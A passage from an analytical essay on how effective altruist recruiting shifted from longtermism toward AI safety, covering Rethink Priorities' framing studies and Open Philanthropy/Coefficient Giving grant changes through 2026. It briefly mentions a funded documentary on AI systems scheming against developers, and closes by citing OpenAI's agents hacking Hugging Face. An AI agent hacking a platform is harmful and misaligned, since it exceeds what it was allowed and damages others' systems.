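When Barnes posted his criticism, David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that he knew of no study that directly compared the frames. He didn't think the answer was obvious, and his group's private tests had often produced surprises. In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill had cited earlier tests in which people preferred the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk". In the Manifund funding proposal *experiments to test ea longtermist framings and branding*, the researchers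 complained that the debate had rested largely on a priori speculation. They raised money for new experiments, and Open Philanthropy added more funding.

Rethink Priorities published the results of three pilot studies in November 2024. In one, about 2,100 American adults saw terms, descriptions without the terms, or both, and rated how much they liked each. Longtermism did badly in all three conditions, while global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated ideas and causes from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. A randomly chosen British adult had about a 78% chance of rating AI safety above longtermism. Respondents were most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last.

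In the remaining study, about 1,400 Americans saw milder or more controversial descriptions of various causes. They generally liked the controversial versions less, but mentioning the destruction of humanity made no apparent difference in the description of pandemics.

These results give limited support to Zabel's choice of words. The description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned people hundreds or thousands of years away, while the description of catastrophic risks listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. A more concrete description of longtermism might have done better. Participants also rated several ideas side by side, whereas a student at a freshers' fair usually hears one pitch. But the studies show that people should put little trust in their intuitions about these comparisons. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of them, and the markets got four wrong,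 mostly by overrating effective giving and effective altruism.

Rethink Priorities had tested the moral arguments themselves in an undated pilot. *Longtermism summary*, by DM, reports that respondents on average agreed with an argument for putting people alive today first, while their answers to an argument for longtermism centred on the midpoint of the scale. Doubting that anyone can influence the distant future and caring more about people alive now were separate attitudes, and each was associated with less support for longtermist policies. A recruiter who starts with longtermism may have to overcome both.

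The evidence gives less support to Zabel's suggestion that recruiters tell people they might die. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This result matters a great deal for a mass campaign but less for recruiting a few hundred researchers and policy specialists.

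Nobody in these studies had to change jobs or even join a group. Rethink Priorities planned to make its research more like real recruiting by showing each person one realistic advert and measuring their interest in joining a mailing list.

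## How Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants changed, 2023 to 2026

By October 2023, Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy had changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Capacity building means bringing people into a field and supporting them there, for example through courses, fellowships, groups and events, rather than funding the research or policy work itself.

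### The team's new name

Open Philanthropy had renamed its whole longtermist side "global catastrophic risks". In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question session for a hiring round, a staff member explained that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology, so staff had surveyed opinion and picked the name from a few contenders. The staff member said the change marked no "sharp break" from how they had operated "for the last while", and didn't think it implied any specific change of strategy. Open Philanthropy had already used the name for this side of its work in 2015 and 2018.

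That reason is very close to the thesis of Zabel's post, published four months earlier, but the answer doesn't mention the post. Zabel ran the team and had circulated her draft in the summer of 2022, so her colleagues could have adopted the argument long before she published it. They could also have reached it without her. If grantmaking had changed before the name did, a post from June 2023 can't have started the change.

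Zabel denied Barnes's suspicion that the new name was mainly about public relations, and the answer is consistent with her denial. It is weak evidence, though, because an employer worried about its image would be unlikely to say so while recruiting. The best evidence that the post helped change any name comes from Giving What We Can, where Townsend partly credited the post for a cause area's new name.

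Open Philanthropy still chose its causes the way effective altruists do, while telling recruits that they could join for other reasons. On its official page, it explained the focus on catastrophes by "scope-sensitive giving", which means caring more about a harm when it affects more people.

### Zabel hands over

Zabel stopped leading the team in early 2024, well under a year after she published her post. Berger (2024), the chief executive, announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Eli Rose would lead it during the search for a permanent head. Berger added that Zabel had spent about a year looking for a chance to step back, so she was probably already hoping to leave when she published the post. Rose kept the job, and he and his colleagues made the later changes.

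Around the time of the handover, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an EA research group, reviewed funding for EA infrastructure. It found that the team's grants had tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fallen by a third in 2023. CEARCH's researchers expected the team to keep prioritising the risk from advanced AI. They also noticed much greater interest among funders in building fields and movements outside EA, such as AI safety.

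### Two calls for proposals in place of one

On 13 August 2024 the team replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new ones. In the larger one, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal start from the possibility that AI will change civilisation within decades and ask for projects that help people deal with the risks. They mention effective altruism only when naming the other call.

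The projects they had already funded included BlueDot's online courses on AI safety and governance, the MATS training program for researchers in Berkeley, and ML4Good's bootcamps in Europe. They also described hypothetical projects they would like to see. In 2021 these had included a summer school on longtermism. The new examples included a retreat for law students interested in AI risk, an information security course for software engineers, a conference for economists on transformative AI, and a documentary about whether powerful AI systems might scheme against their developers. Most of the new examples are for people who already have a profession, and none requires learning moral philosophy first.

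The companion call, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, covered effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects. It was narrower in form, open to programmes and events but not to media or local groups. Its examples were closer to the old style of recruiting and included EA Global (the main EA conference series) and Condor Camp (a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk).

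The split was of limited importance. Rose and Bergal told applicants that their choice of call was unlikely to affect the outcome, and anyone whose project had fitted the 2021 call but neither of the new ones could still use a general form. By 2024, though, the team was using the AI call to invite people to recruit directly for work on AI risk, much as Zabel had proposed, and on a larger scale than the few AI examples in the 2021 call. But Zabel herself preferred a broad frame built around existential risk and the most important century, and a call about transformative AI is closer to the narrower recruiting that others had urged on her.

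### University groups

Since mid-2022 the team had also paid for student groups, through a scheme called the University Group Organizer Fellowship. On 10 December 2024, Rose, in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that EA groups would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) instead, while AI safety groups would stay with Open Philanthropy. He also ended stipends for undergraduate organisers of every kind of group. From January 2025 the arrangements were as follows:

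| Cost | Who paid for EA groups | Who paid for AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Food, events and retreats | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| Undergraduate organisers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Graduate organisers, part-time | Nobody | Open Philanthropy |
| Full-time organisers | CEA | Open Philanthropy |

The Centre for Effective Altruism was funding only two full-time organisers and said it would look into paying part-time organisers later. So for the time being, a graduate student could get a stipend from Open Philanthropy for running an AI safety group, but could not get one from either organisation for running an EA group.

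Rose's reasons for this were mostly administrative, though it looks like a shift from EA to AI. His team had more to do than in 2022, and small grants to students take a lot of attention. CEA already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them, and it had run the funding before 2022. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also wanted to focus on fewer things. Rose stressed that Good Ventures was not abandoning EA groups the way it was abandoning research on whether digital minds matter morally. He wrote that he still thought student groups were very effective, and he didn't mention Zabel's post.

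Later events support him. In 2025 the team closed the rest of the scheme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that brings people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same explanation as before, adding that until then there had been no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups. So the EA groups left first largely because a suitable organisation already existed to take them on.

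The decision on stipends is closer to Zabel's concerns. American undergraduates had typically been getting $21 to $27 an hour. In the team's surveys, organisers said the money made them more motivated and effective and led them to work longer hours, but that other students often viewed it somewhat unfavourably. Rose wanted organisers to spend their "weirdness points" wisely, since they already had unusual ideas to explain. Nanda had made the same argument about longtermism. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, objected in the comments that an EA group exists to teach students about cost-effectiveness, so it starts badly if it gives up a cost-effective expense because those students might find it strange. Another commenter replied that paying organisers also has a drawback, because it makes it harder to appeal to people's altruism.

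### Coefficient Giving

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly because journalists kept confusing it with OpenAI. It turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can support, and divided the capacity-building programme between a fund for transformative AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally. According to Coefficient Giving, the team kept the same members, structure and work, which had always combined AI projects with projects that addressed several risks.

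In the announcement, the organisation answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with EA would change, and said it would keep funding organisations like CEA that help the EA community grow. Coefficient Giving's page for its more general fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, still lists projects that strengthen the EA movement among those the fund supports, and names Rose as programme director.

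### How much money, and for whom

The team had four members in March 2022. Bergal (2026) reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it had 11 by March 2026, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, compared with the figure of about $60 million that Zabel reported for 2021. Bergal described its work as "mostly focused on AI".

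Its biggest grantees, according to Bergal, included MATS and BlueDot, which are specific to AI, and CEA and 80,000 Hours, which came out of EA. She also named Constellation and LISA, which provide offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.

The AI organisations are less separate from EA than they appear in that list. MATS began as a side project of students in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its director, Ryan Kidd, became interested in near-term AI through EA in about 2020 and helped run an EA group during his physics doctorate. A new recruit may still learn about AI safety at MATS without hearing much about EA.

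80,000 Hours had already shifted much of its focus to AI. A couple who had been among its largest donors from 2014 to 2018 stopped considering it for donations. In a comment on CEARCH's report, the husband complained that it put AI far above other causes and drew people out of good careers elsewhere. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours focused on existential risk because it judged that most pressing, and that it could change its mind. It has since started a video channel, *AI in Context*. CEA, by contrast, took on more responsibility for EA groups and said that universities were still especially promising places to introduce people to EA ideas.

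Spending on AI as a whole grew even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals also cover technical safety research and security, so most of the growth may not have been in recruiting. Technical AI safety grants alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and one research organisation, Resolution, received $160 million in 2026.

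Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because its staff and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors. Neither reason comes from Zabel's post, though she did predict that shorter timelines would make recruiters who opened with EA seem out of touch. When Coefficient Giving invited newcomers to join the field in 2026, it sent them to BlueDot and to 80,000 Hours' material on AI, and didn't mention EA or longtermism.

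In 2025 Zabel launched a team to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. She is managing director of Short Timelines Special Projects, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* page.

### Why the public grants can't measure the shift

Zabel had asked for a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort. The public grants database is too incomplete to check for this by comparing the shares of the team's grants that went to EA-branded and AI-specific recipients in 2022 and in 2025. It generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), Berger warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of Open Philanthropy's work and said he might drop it. A commenter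 on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), an outside analysis, estimated that the database was missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

Suppose the records are missing half the grant money, and 30% of the recorded money went to EA-branded recipients. The true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the missing money went to them, to 65%, if all of it did.

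Even with a complete database, the recipients would be hard to classify. CEA is strongly EA-branded, but its grants from Open Philanthropy include $250,000 for an AI safety office at Harvard and $5.3 million for a biosecurity coworking space. 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI but also brings in people who care about other causes. David Moss of Rethink Priorities reported that in the EA Survey from the end of 2022, 28.6% of the people who had come through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the top rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents.

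Open Philanthropy continued to fund EA after 2022. It gave CEA $26 million in general support in 2022, $15.7 million across two grants in 2023, and $23.2 million in May 2024. These sums don't reliably show whether its annual support rose or fell, because a single grant can cover more than one year.

### How people said they came in

The team's surveys bear more directly on Zabel's question, since respondents reported what had led them to this work. Rose thought most of the influences reported in the 2020 survey had operated between 2015 and 2018. University groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the impact that respondents credited to EA groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55%. Respondents complained more often about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community than about others. This is slight evidence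 that the choice of frame can repel people, although respondents also said that some of the same rationalist sources had done a great deal of good.

In 2023 the team ran a similar survey of 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked respondents to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong (11%). Far fewer named programmes devoted to AI safety, with six people naming MATS and five naming the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

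This appears to support the counterargument that Zabel found strongest, that surprisingly few people had come in through concern about AI risk alone. But the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when most outreach started from EA and the AI programmes were tiny. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, whereas the programme now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each. To judge which route works better, you'd need to know how much effort went into each. If recruiters had spent nine times as much on EA-first outreach and got four times as many people from it, the direct route would have looked like a failure in the survey despite producing more than twice as many people per dollar.

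The sample was also ad hoc. Some respondents came through the same organisations whose influence the survey was measuring, and people answering a funder's questions may think first of what it funds. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the results. "University group" could also mean either an EA group or an AI safety group.

The life stories in Bergal's post show why that matters. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants on AI governance, got interested in AI safety by arguing with friends from the EA group at Oxford. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought since he was young that superintelligence would be frightening, and joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students. Both could truthfully have answered "university group". Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know anyone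 was working on the problem until he got to college. He and Kaufman lacked other people to work with, and moral philosophy doesn't seem to have drawn either of them to the field. Nanda, who wanted to simplify the pitch, took the older route himself, through Harry Potter fan fiction, LessWrong, the EA group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours. Bergal admits that she picked these stories, so they show which routes exist but not how common each one is.

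She thinks that before 2023, many more of the people doing important AI safety work had come to it through EA than directly, and that it is now more common for people to encounter AI safety "right away". She gives no figures, but her team sees a large part of the field.

SPAR, a part-time research programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026) reports that many were weak but that the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent developments, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.
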